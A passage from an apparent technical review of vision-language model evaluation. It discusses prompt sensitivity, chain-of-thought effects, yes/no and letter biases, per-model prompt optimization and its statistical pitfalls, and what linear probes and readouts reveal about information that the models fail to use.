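Evidence from text models favours Xie and colleagues' account. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on ARC, a set of science questions, and almost all the tuned versions were less sensitive to prompt changes. Larger models were also less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a prompt change. A model that follows instructions well should score lower when the prompt tells it to be careless, but its score should stay the same when the prompt is reworded without changing the meaning. Ismithdeen and colleagues'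 61 prompts include both kinds of change.

A prompt could also hurt a model that can't reliably follow its instructions. *MMMU-Pro* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, compares direct answers with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning first. With chain-of-thought prompting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 42.7% to 55.0%, LLaVA-OneVision-72B gained very little, and VILA1.5-40B got significantly worse. The paper suggests that VILA may have struggled to produce the explanation or to keep to the answer format. Counting VILA's unreadable replies would be a simple way to check whether format was a problem.

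### Which model families stay steady

*PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang et al., 2025) tested 22 VLMs from seven families on seven datasets, using 11 variations of each prompt where the dataset allowed. Six keep the right answer the same. Three of these turn the question into an instruction, shorten it or lengthen it, and the other three blur, brighten or rotate the image. The remaining five variations change the right answer, for example by asking which animal has shorter fur instead of longer fur, or by swapping the two pictures, so they test more than prompt sensitivity.

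Their reliability score combines accuracy with certainty. To measure certainty, they use a statistical method called conformal prediction to build a set C of likely answers, which should contain the right one at least 90% of the time. If P is the set of all the options, then

Certainty = 1 − (|C| − 1)/(|P| − 1)

Reliability = (2 × accuracy − 1) × certainty

A model has a certainty of 1 if only one answer is likely, and 0 if all of them are. With 80% accuracy and a certainty of 0.5, its reliability is 0.3. With 20% accuracy and the same certainty, its reliability is −0.3, because the model is confidently wrong more often than right.

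Scores also need adjusting for chance accuracy, which changes with the prompt. Adding "not" to a three-option question leaves two right answers, so the expected accuracy of guessing rises from 33% to 67%. Schmalfuss and colleagues therefore rescale accuracy so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, which turns 70% into 0.55 on the original question but only 0.10 on the negated one. For reliability, they raise accuracy to the power m = log 2/log(1/r), where r is the chance level. This converts chance accuracy to 1/2, which gives a reliability of 0.

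They also measure consistency, which is whether the answer stays the same when it should and changes when it should. These are some of the calibrated averages:

| Model | Reliability | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL2-40B | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Cambrian-34B | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| InternVL2-2B | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.06 | 0.14 |

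InternVL2 was the steadiest family. Larger models usually did better within a family, but family mattered more than size. For example, InternVL2-2B nearly tied with LLaVA-1.5-13B. Reliability is an imperfect measure of steadiness, because a model that is more accurate on every prompt gets a higher reliability score even if its answers vary just as much.

Schmalfuss and colleagues suspect that training data explains the differences between model families. InternVL2, Cambrian, LLaVA-1.6 and LLaVA-1.5 rank in that order by both reliability and amount of training data. Qwen-VL trained on 1.4 billion examples but did badly, so they add that data quality matters too. Their figures make the effect of quality hard to confirm. CogVLM Chat trained on lightly filtered data, yet its reliability of 0.26 is close to Cambrian-8B's 0.28 and above the 0.18 and 0.22 of the two 7B versions of LLaVA-1.6, which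 trained on carefully selected data. For InternVL2, they have no rating of data quality and only an estimate of data size. The families also differ in design and training method, so the comparison can only suggest that training data is the cause.

### Which prompts a model met in training

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Investigating the Scaling Effect of Instruction Templates for Training Multimodal Language Model*. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 repeatedly on the same 665,000 examples, changing only the number of templates they used to phrase the instructions, from 10 to 15,000. They scored each version on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks, using 128 templates, 25 of which they had written by hand and kept out of training.

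| Model | Average accuracy | Average gap between best and worst template |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 48.9% | 13.9 points |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 5,000 templates | 54.2% | 8.8 points |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, original | 54.1% | 10.2 points |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, 100 templates | 55.2% | 9.3 points |

The underlying data stayed the same, so this is good evidence that varied phrasing in training makes the smaller model more accurate and less sensitive to phrasing. With the handwritten templates, the gap between its best and worst scores narrowed on all five benchmarks. The larger model's gap narrowed on three and widened on two. Wang and colleagues also used these same benchmarks to choose the best of six template counts for each model, which could account for the larger model's 1.1-point gain in accuracy.

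The experiment gives less support to the idea that a model does best with prompts it has already seen. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the smaller model gained 5.2 points on templates from its training and 6.0 points on the handwritten ones. The variety of training templates seems to have helped it handle new phrasing in general. Testing whether familiarity explains a model's preference for a particular prompt would require a different experiment, such as training two copies of a model on different templates and checking whether each does best with its own.

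### Whether the model reasons before it answers

Telling models to give only the final answer affects them unequally, because some reason anyway. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured this in 29 open text models. They asked for only the final answer, then counted the replies longer than 16 tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the share of these longer replies ranged from 0% to 100% across models. The researchers also forced direct answers by writing the start of the reply themselves and limiting the model to 16 more tokens.

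They then tried four wordings of the request for the final answer. On GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems, every model whose share of long replies changed substantially was more accurate when that share was higher. These models' accuracy on forced answers stayed about the same. The wording therefore seems to have affected accuracy by changing how often the models reasoned.

The commercial model Qwen4-Max wrote long replies to 79% of the MATH-500 questions it received, even with its reasoning mode off and an instruction to show no working. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its score by 2.7 points compared with asking it to answer directly, and by 16.0 points compared with forcing it to. A benchmark that uses the prompt "answer directly" may therefore compare a model that follows the instruction with one that reasons first, which puts the first model at a disadvantage.

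VLMs also differ in how they respond to a chain-of-thought prompt. In tests for *MME-Reasoning* (2025), the prompt lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-VL models, which tended to write out their reasoning without being told to. InternVL3 models normally answered directly, and the prompt made their replies much longer. This lowered the 7B version's score but raised the scores of the 38B and 78B versions. *MME-Reasoning* hypothesizes that small models write reasoning too poor to help them, and that the extra instruction interferes with models that already reason.

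Many visual tasks don't benefit from more reasoning. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with chain-of-thought on 12 kinds of task, using 14 models that don't reason at length by default. On average, chain-of-thought raised scores by 6.1% on maths and 4.9% on questions about several images, but lowered them by 4.8% on counting objects and 4.6% on locating things in an image. On logic and algorithm puzzles, it tended to help larger models and hurt smaller ones.

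Chain-of-thought prompts raise some models' scores and lower others. In *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), such a prompt lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 83.4% to 79.2% on questions about charts, and InternVL3.5-4B from 86.3% to 82.3%. *Learning to Group and Order* (2026) reports clear drops for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B on vision benchmarks when the prompt left room for reasoning before the answer letter. On one task in *MM-CoT* (2025), however, the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 32% to 44.2%. A letter-only prompt can therefore understate a large model's ability on a reasoning task and still be the best prompt for a small model reading a chart.

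Jin and colleagues suggest that the losses occur because models attend more to their own text and less to the image as a reply gets longer. They observed this shift in attention but did not alter it to see whether accuracy recovered, so its role in the losses is still a conjecture.

### Which answer the model gives by default

Some models favour one answer whatever the image shows. Wu and Latecki (2026), in *Describe, Don't Decide*, asked eight VLMs with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether two things in a picture had the same colour or material. Five of the models leaned towards "different" and three towards "same". About three quarters of the pairs really were different, which rewarded one lean and punished the other. The last two columns of this table follow from the first two:

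| Model | Accuracy when the same | Accuracy when different | With 75% different | With 50% different |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.6% | 97.0% | 79% | 61% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 76.2% | 51.8% | 58% | 64% |

Qwen3.5 leads by 21 points on the benchmark but would be slightly behind if half of the pairs matched. A rewording that makes both models more likely to answer "same" could help one and hurt the other for the same reason.

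Wu and Latecki also asked each question twice, once asking whether the two things were the same and once asking whether they were different. On 31.4% of the questions, the models contradicted themselves by giving the same answer both times. A model whose only bias was to consistently favour "different" would answer no to the first version and yes to the second, so these contradictions suggest that the models also favoured the word "yes" or "no".

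Difficulty seeing the objects explains little of this. When the researchers cropped and enlarged the two objects, average accuracy rose only from 68.2% to 69.3%. When they asked the models to describe each object separately and used a fixed rule to compare the descriptions, accuracy rose to 83.8%. They also gave the descriptions back to seven of the models and repeated the original question, which raised accuracy by 6.8 points with the image and 15.0 points without it. The models had usually identified the colours correctly but then answered wrongly when they decided with the image present.

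Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, looked for a cause inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answered "yes" more than 90% of the time on three benchmarks where about half of the right answers were "yes". The researchers shifted attention in the model's last eight layers from the system message and other tokens that come before the image to the image and the question. The model then said "yes" less often. On Winoground, which tests captions that differ only in word order, it got both questions of a pair right more than twice as often. On MME, a broader benchmark, it also said "yes" less often but did not become more accurate.

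Training can also change whether a model favours "yes" or "no". *VaPR* (2025) reports that LLaVA and Qwen models favoured "yes" after ordinary fine-tuning, but "no" after further training on pairs of better and worse answers. The paper attributes the change to better perception and reasoning, but on a benchmark with paired questions, a preference for "no" is also a bias. The problem persists in newer models, at least on text. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong preferences for "yes" in some current models and for "no" in others.

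### Writing a prompt for each model

Xie and colleagues responded to these differences by searching for a separate prompt for each model. One of their examples comes from MMT-Bench, a broad collection of visual tasks, and asks whether a person is wearing a helmet:

| Prompt | LLaVA-1.5-7B | DeepSeek-VL-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original short question | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| A longer version that begins "Evaluate if" | 0.88 | 0.61 |
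| Nearly the same text, phrased as a question | 0.69 | 0.83 |

LLaVA leads by 27 points with one of the longer prompts and trails by 14 with the other. With roughly 180 test questions, sampling error is unlikely to explain either difference. Xie and colleagues don't establish why the phrasing matters so much.

Their method, TP-Eval, works as follows:

1. The model under test answers about 20 labelled examples with the benchmark's original prompt. GPT-4o mini extracts its choices, and a program computes the accuracy a.
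2. A small language model, BERT, turns the current prompt and the original into vectors. The cosine similarity s between them measures how far the wording has drifted.
3. The scorer combines the two as 0.8a + 0.2s.
4. GPT-4o mini looks at the wrong answers, along with the images and correct answers, and writes down what may be wrong with the prompt.
5. The optimizer, also GPT-4o mini, receives the eight best prompts so far with their scores and error notes, and writes three new ones. A limit on how many words it may change gets tighter as the search goes on.
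6. After 16 rounds, the program scores all the prompts again as 0.6a + 0.4s and keeps the best.

The final scoring guards against prompts that happen to suit the 20 examples. Suppose one prompt gets 18 of them right and has a similarity of 0.70, while another gets 17 right and has a similarity of 0.85. The first scores higher during the search (0.86 to 0.85), but the second scores higher in the final scoring (0.85 to 0.82). When Xie and colleagues kept the 0.8 weight for the final choice, the chosen prompts did worse on the test.

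They applied the method to 83 MMT-Bench tasks and scored the results on separate test questions:

| Model | Original prompts | Tailored prompts | Tasks improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.4 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 55.2 | 57.3 | 21 |
| Mini-InternVL-Chat-4B | 54.6 | 56.9 | 16 |

The average prompt gaps are only 2 to 4 points, but scores on some tasks changed much more. When asked whether two pictures had any similarities, LLaVA answered yes to all 180 questions and scored 23%. A tailored prompt raised its score to 52%. If yes and no were the only options, that is still below the 77% a model would have scored by always answering no.

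Tailored prompts can also lower a model's scores, and LLaVA did about 6% worse with them on six tasks. In a version of the method without error notes, the optimizer wrote a prompt that fixed option A as "normal" and option B as "abnormal", although the options were in random order. Measured accuracy rose, but Xie and colleagues consider the result misleading.

### Optimizers that can see the image

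An optimizer that reads only questions and answers can detect that a model misread a chart, but not what it missed. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called CMVF. A stronger VLM, Qwen3.5-9B, is given each image that the target model got wrong and describes what is relevant to the question. It isn't given the model's answer or the correct one at this stage, so the description can't be fitted to them. It then compares its descriptions with up to 30 of the errors, summarises what the target model tends to miss, and uses the summary to rewrite the prompt. The new prompt is readable text, unlike a soft prompt, which consists of learned vectors.

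The rewritten prompts resemble checklists. The chart prompt tells the model to read the axis labels, units and legend before comparing values. TextVQA tests whether models can read text in images, but TextGrad, one of the competing optimizers, produced a prompt for it that told the model to ignore any text in the image.

Liu and colleagues compared CMVF with five optimizers that cannot see the images. These are average scores on eight benchmarks:

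| Target model | Best of the other optimizers | CMVF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 55.6 | 58.7 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 53.8 | 55.9 |

These gains are measured against other optimized prompts, so they are only part of the prompt gap. On Qwen3.5-4B, feedback of the same length produced without access to the images gave 71.9. Adding raw descriptions of the images gave 72.8, and the full method gave 75.0. Access to the images helped, but the summary of repeated errors seems to have mattered just as much.

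The two studies give different impressions of whether prompts transfer between models. When Xie and colleagues gave LLaVA and DeepSeek the prompts they had optimized for InternVL, both models got worse. Liu and colleagues moved prompts from each of the other three models to Qwen3.5-4B, which then scored between 71.5 and 73.1. They note that all three results beat the 70.3 from a TextGrad prompt written for Qwen3.5-4B itself. But DSPy, the best optimizer after CMVF on this model, reached 72.0, which beat one of the three transferred prompts. Qwen3.5-4B's own CMVF prompt scored 1.9 to 3.5 points higher on average than the transferred prompts, although two of them beat it on charts.

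Advice such as "check the legend" could plausibly help any model, while changing "Is" to "Evaluate if" may help only one. This difference would reconcile the two results, but neither study tests it, and Liu and colleagues tested transfer to only one model.

### How much of the best score is luck

TP-Eval's 16 rounds of three prompts give 48 candidates, all scored on about 20 examples. Suppose that every one of them has a true accuracy of 60%. The standard error of each score is sqrt(0.6 × 0.4/20), or about 11 points. The highest of 48 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.23 standard errors above the mean, so the best observed score would be

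60% + 2.23 × 11 points ≈ 84%

An exact calculation with whole numbers of correct answers gives 83%. The evaluator would seem to find a prompt gap of more than 20 points, even though all the prompts are equally good.

The real inflation is smaller because the candidates are not independent. They are edited versions of one another, and the same model answers the same 20 questions with each. If those questions happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, which doesn't help any one prompt stand out. If the scores of any two prompts have a correlation of c, the extra 24 points are multiplied by sqrt(1 − c). The expected best score is then about 77% when c is 0.5 and 71% when c is 0.8. TP-Eval also considers similarity to the original prompt, so it doesn't always pick the prompt with the highest accuracy. Some prompts also really are better, so part of the winner's lead is genuine.

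However, the optimizer sees the 20 examples and their correct answers, and it builds each round on the prompts that scored best. It can therefore adapt a prompt to those particular questions, as well as select prompts that scored well by chance.

On a held-out test, the winning prompt in the example would score 60% on average, because the luck that made it win doesn't carry over to new questions, and the evaluator would correctly find no prompt gap. Even with a held-out test, though, a search that uses only 20 examples may miss the best prompt or pick one worse than the original. Xie and colleagues attribute LLaVA's declines on some tasks to the small number of examples. The test also stops protecting against lucky results if the evaluator looks at the score and goes back to try more prompts.

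More examples help with both problems. Liu and colleagues used 150 questions to propose prompts and another 150 to choose among them over 20 steps. By the same calculation, the best of 20 independent prompts, each with a true accuracy of 60%, would score about 67% on 150 questions, instead of 84%.

### One shared prompt or a tailored prompt for each model

Xie and colleagues argue that a model's true capability is its performance with the best prompt, since people who use these models also reword their requests until they get a good answer. On this view, giving every model the same prompt is unfair. In the helmet task, the choice of shared prompt determines which model scores highest.

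The case for a shared prompt is that people often have no labelled examples to tune on. *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (2026), which tested how a system finds objects from a description, warns that the best-case prompt overstates real-world performance. On more than 55% of the images, the system selected different regions when the researchers reworded the description. Ismithdeen and colleagues are similarly concerned that developers often report results from carefully chosen prompts. A developer with more time to search for prompts can get a higher score without having a better model.

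Tailoring the prompt to each model doesn't remove the evaluator's influence either, because the result depends on the optimizer. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 62.3 with prompts from the optimizer OPRO and 75.0 with CMVF. Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat LLaVA-1.6-7B with five of the six main methods but lost to it by a point with OPRO. The best prompt may also change from one dataset to the next. *I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (2026), a benchmark on memes, tested two prompts on several VLMs and found no clear sign that either consistently suited a particular model. An evaluator may therefore need a new search and new labelled examples for every task as well as every model.

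The choice between shared and tailored prompts depends on the purpose of the comparison. An evaluator who wants to know which model will do better for people who type ordinary questions can average scores over many shared prompts, so that the result doesn't depend on one wording. Tailored prompts are fairer for measuring what each model can do, provided that every model gets the same optimizer, number of attempts and labelled examples, and that the final score comes from separate questions. The two approaches sometimes produce the same ranking. In TP-Eval, tailoring reduced DeepSeek's lead over LLaVA from 4.8 points to 2.9, but the order of the three models didn't change.

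## What the model's internal signals hold that its answers do not show

When no prompt raises a VLM's score above chance, the vision encoder may have missed the detail needed to answer the question, or the language model may have received the detail and failed to use it. Both failures produce the same score, so researchers try to tell them apart by examining the model's internal vectors. Because this requires access to the vectors, the evidence comes from open models, most of them small.

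### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to test whether they contain some information. They keep the model's weights fixed, run labelled images through it and save the vectors from one layer, usually averaging them into a single vector x for each image. For each possible answer k, training finds a list of weights w(k) and a constant b(k). The probe then picks the answer with the highest score:

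score(k) = w(k) · x + b(k)

The researchers test the probe on images that were not in its training data. The probe can only add up weighted numbers from the vectors, so high accuracy means the answer is easy to extract from them.

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, used probes to find out why VLMs failed at tasks that are easy for people. These tasks included detecting whether two circles overlap and counting how many times two lines cross (zero, one or two). They trained the probes on the encoder's output vectors for 8,880 images of circles and 4,410 of lines.

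| Model | Lines: probe | Lines: model's answer | Circles: probe | Circles: model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3.5 | 99.5% | 33.1% | 99.8% | 73.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 100% | 37.8% | 100% | 83.6% |

Phi-3.5's answers about the lines were no better than guessing among three options, yet a probe could get the right count from its encoder almost every time. Probes on the vectors just after the projector did equally well, so neither the encoder nor the projector had lost the information.

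A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. A probe might recover the thickness of the lines from the same vectors, even if thickness never affects an answer. To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the answer changes.

The probe may also have learned to do part of the task itself, since it was trained on thousands of labelled examples and the VLM was given only a question. When Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained a probe on circles that were well apart or overlapped a lot, it did badly on circles that nearly touched. A probe trained on the close cases scored 100% on both kinds of image. The encoder's vectors were the same for both probes, so the rule for turning them into an answer depended on the probe's training.

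Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, tried to rule this out by also training probes on randomly shuffled labels. They argue that a probe that does well with the real labels and badly with the shuffled ones must be reading information from the vectors. This check is weak because, if shuffling breaks every link between images and labels, no classifier can beat chance on new images, however much of the task it can learn. A safer method is to compare the vectors using a fixed rule that needs no training, called a readout here to distinguish it from a trained probe.

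### Where the information drops out

Chandhok and colleagues placed probes after the encoder, after the projector and at the output of the language model. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B they found:

| Task | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Language model probe | Written answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common objects | 97.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Counting up to four | 94.4% | 95.7% | 81.2% | 81.2% |
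| Dog breeds | 90.4% | 87.2% | 37.5% | 31.0% |

On dog breeds, even the probe at the language model's output does badly, so the correct breed is already hard to recover at that point, before the model writes its answer. A larger language model helped. The 34B version named 49.4% of the breeds correctly, although the encoder probe's accuracy hardly changed.

Chandhok and colleagues suspect a lack of relevant training. Only about 1,100 of the 665,000 examples in LLaVA's fine-tuning data (0.17%) concern dog breeds. The team did not test whether adding more dog-breed examples improved the answers.

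### Learned prompts and fine-tuning on the same models

A prompt search could in principle recover information that the language model receives but doesn't use. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, tested this by comparing readouts, learned prompts and fine-tuning on the same VLMs. They studied four VLMs that shared a language model, Vicuna, but had different vision encoders: DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and one trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs.

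Three of their six tasks ask which of four marked points in one picture matches a reference point in another. For these, the readout takes the encoder's vector at each point and picks the option most similar to the reference:

answer = the option k with the highest cos(x(REF), x(k))

Simple comparisons also sufficed for matching art styles and for finding the picture that shows a different object. Only the depth task needed training, for a decoder that estimates distances. The results with DINOv2 were:

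| Task | Encoder | VLM | VLM with a blank image | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 25% |
| Matching points in the same scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 25% |
| Matching parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% | 25% |
| Which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 50% |
| Matching art styles | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% | 50% |
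| Finding the different object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% | 32.5% |

The drop from readout to VLM, averaged over the four encoders, ranged from 15 points for parts of similar objects to 45 for points in the same scene. The VLMs' choice of letters also changed little when a blank image replaced the real one. DINOv2 gave the best readout on five of the six tasks, but the VLM built on it did not come first on any, so ranking the encoders by their VLMs' scores would have given the wrong order.

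The readout's task is easier than the VLM's. On the matching tasks, a separate program finds the markers and supplies their locations to the readout, while the VLM has to find the markers, read their letters and compare the points. The VLM also receives the pictures joined into one image. To check whether joining the pictures lowered scores, Fu and colleagues gave separate pictures to three other VLMs on the different-object task. LLaVA-NeXT and Phi-3 stayed near chance, at 34% and 32%, and Qwen-VL reached 43%. All three were below the 48% to 60% reached by readouts from the four encoders.

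Fu and colleagues then applied their readouts at each layer of the projector and language model. Accuracy generally held up, although with DINOv2 it fell sharply in the final layer on two tasks. The information therefore survived through most of the language model, at least in a form that a similarity comparison could use.

Fu and colleagues next trained soft prompts of 1, 5 and 10 vectors on each task. A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors that goes before the ordinary prompt. Training adjusts these vectors while the model's weights stay fixed. The vectors don't have to correspond to real words, so ten of them can do anything that ten extra tokens of text could do, and more. Accuracy rose only slightly, with little further gain after the first one to five vectors, and stayed well below that of the readouts.

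Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, with the same number of trainable parameters in each. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that are added to them. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model raised accuracy the most.

| | Soft prompts | Fine-tuning one part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trainable numbers | At most about 41,000 | 16.7 million |
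| Labelled examples per task | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Effect on accuracy | Small gains that soon level off | Largest gains from the language model |

This comparison uses the same models and tasks, so it is much better evidence than a comparison across separate studies. But fine-tuning had five times as many examples and about 400 times as many trainable parameters, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of its advantage came from changing the weights rather than from the extra examples and parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that they have ruled out prompt sensitivity as the bottleneck. That conclusion is too strong, because a written prompt can add far more than ten tokens and ask the model to reason first.

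Fine-tuning the language model also reduced its preference for certain answer letters. On points in the same scene, 49% of the original VLM's answers would have had to change for it to choose each letter as often as that letter was correct. This share fell to 12% after fine-tuning the language model and 36% after fine-tuning the projector, but was 50% after fine-tuning the encoder. Balancing the letters alone would only raise accuracy to chance, but the fine-tuned language model also attended more to the marked points.

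Results from these VLMs may exaggerate the language model's role because of how the VLMs were trained. According to Fu and colleagues, the training that joined each encoder to Vicuna changed only the projector, so Vicuna's weights were never adjusted to work with pictures. They found similar drops from readout to answer in InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, which were trained more extensively, but their soft-prompt results cover only the four Vicuna models.

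Later work also found unused information in more thoroughly trained VLMs. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) reports that deep layers often attend to the right part of an image even when the answer is wrong. Masking the image to highlight those regions raised accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without further training. Like the gain from Li and colleagues' shrunken images, this gain is part of neither the prompt gap nor the fine-tuning gap.

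### Counts that the model gets wrong

El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, trained probes on two InternVL2 models and two Qwen3-VL models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used simple pictures of one to nine objects and real images from the CountBench dataset. The probes read the vector at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Some probes predicted the true count, some predicted the count the model would give, and some predicted whether that answer would be wrong.

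Three of the four probe designs recovered the true count with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 80%. InternVL2-1B answered only 24% to 30% of the simple pictures correctly, so its internal vectors must often have encoded the right number when its answer was wrong. Probes for the true count levelled off in earlier layers, while probes for the model's answer performed best near the final layer. This suggests that the right number is available before the model computes its answer.

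To test whether the number affects the answer, the researchers changed InternVL2-1B's vectors as it ran. They took the probe's weights for the true count, w(true), and for the count that the model had given, w(given), and pushed the vector x from one towards the other:

d = (w(true) − w(given)) / |w(true) − w(given)|

new x = x + α × RMS(x) × d

RMS(x) is the typical size of the numbers in x, and α sets the strength of the push. On pictures with mixed colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%. Pushes in random directions did not help, and very strong pushes in the probe's direction made the answers worse, so the direction does influence the model's answers. But the researchers used the right answer to choose each direction, and more than half of the answers were still wrong, so the result is weak evidence about how well the model could count unaided.

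*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) gives similar evidence for other visual features. Changing a model's internal vectors could make it describe a red flower as blue. The more the vectors for two concepts overlapped, the more often specific errors occurred.

El-Shangiti and colleagues also used the error probe to decide when to ask again. If it put the chance of an error at 50% or more, they told the model that its answer was definitely wrong and asked for the correct count. They compared this with reprompting on every picture, and with reprompting on the same number of pictures chosen at random:

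| Model and pictures | First answer | Every picture | Random pictures | Probe decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL2-1B, mixed colours and shapes | 26.5% | 23.5% | 24.0% | 31.8% |
| InternVL2-4B, mixed colours and shapes | 34.6% | 50.9% | 45.7% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, one colour and mixed shapes | 67.0% | 77.5% | 71.9% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, CountBench | 79.9% | 89.0% | 81.1% | 88.6% |

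The largest gain was 15.6 points, for InternVL2-4B, and the average was 5.3. For InternVL2-4B, though, telling the model on every picture that its answer was wrong worked slightly better. The improvement is mostly a prompt gap, and the probe helps by making a second query unnecessary.

The probe matters more for InternVL2-1B, which got worse when the researchers challenged every answer. But the model may not have recovered a hidden count. It was wrong on 73.5% of the pictures. If a perfect detector caught all those errors and the model then picked at random among the eight other numbers, accuracy would rise by 73.5/8, or about 9 points, which is more than the actual gain of 5.3 points.

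### Details without names

In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that some visual information goes unused because a VLM compares two things by naming them and then comparing the names. This works for a bicycle pedal, but not for a part without a common name, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame.

They tested this by asking models to match a marked item to one of four options in a second picture. They compared items that have a name with items that don't, and let the models either answer directly or reason first. Their readout picks the option whose vectors are most similar to the reference, using whichever layer of the language model works best. For Qwen3-VL-8B they found:

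| Items to match | Direct answer | With reasoning | Readout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object parts with a name | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Object parts without a name | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Familiar shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Invented shapes | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Famous faces | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Unknown faces | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |

Reasoning helped most when the parts had names. On invented shapes, it lowered the model's score by 19 points. Shahgir and colleagues attribute the drop to the model writing false descriptions and then relying on them. An evaluator who tried a chain-of-thought prompt on these shapes would have widened the gap between the model's answers and what its vectors support.

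The readouts also do worse on unnamed items, so some of these items are harder to tell apart. For faces, this difficulty accounts for nearly all of the model's drop, since the readout falls by 19 points from famous to unknown faces and the model's best score falls by 20. For shapes, the readout falls by 14 points and the model's best score by 43, which is much better evidence that names matter.

Shahgir and colleagues then gave the invented shapes names. They fine-tuned two smaller models to name the shapes, using varied tasks with a single image, and never trained them to compare shapes across two pictures. Some models learned ordinary nouns such as "anchor", some learned human names, and some learned random strings of six characters. Their accuracy on the original matching task rose in every case:

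| Model | Before | Random strings | Human names | Ordinary nouns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 29.0% | 62.8% | 70.2% | 86.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.5% | 65.1% | 41.0% | 50.5% |

Even meaningless names more than doubled accuracy. The two models did best with different kinds of name, and the experiment doesn't explain why. Qwen's 86.0% is also higher than its readout's 74.2% before training, so a readout is not an upper limit on what a model can learn to do with an image.

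Fine-tuning, like names, can close the gap. After the researchers fine-tuned the same two models on 1,000 pairs of invented curved shapes, both scored 98.7% on new shapes of the same complexity. Qwen3-VL-2B's score also rose from 34.2% to 99.4% on small mazes, which look nothing like the training shapes, and from 24.0% to 62.8% on much larger mazes. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to compare images directly, but the results do not show whether the training revealed that skill or taught it.

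### Which tasks yield to a learned prompt

In *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling*, Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav (2025) got much larger gains from soft prompts than Fu and colleagues did. They used puzzles in which six images follow a rule, six break it, and the model has to classify one more. Their readout averages the encoder's vectors for each group of six and picks the group whose average is closer to the new image's vector. They call the readout's accuracy the "linear separability ceiling", although a model can score above it.

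In one set of puzzles, OpenWorld, the rule is a general visual concept. Phi-3.5 trained on 500 of these puzzles, with the images placed between parts of the text. Vompa and colleagues then tested it with that layout and with one that puts all the images at the end:

| Method | Training layout | Other layout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 59.0% | 79.4% |
| Soft prompt before and after the images | 90.4% | 83.4% |
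| Soft prompt after the images only | 94.2% | 90.2% |
| LoRA | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Fine-tuning the projector | 90.2% | 73.8% |

The best soft prompt raised the model's score from well below the readout's 84% to well above it. In these models, a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so vectors placed after the images can't change how the model represents the images, only what it does with them. The improvement is therefore strong evidence that the encoder was not the obstacle.

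Part of the gain required no training. Moving the images to the end raised accuracy by 20 points, and a chain-of-thought prompt with the original layout reached 80.6%. Compared with that prompt, the best soft prompt added about 14 points, not 35.

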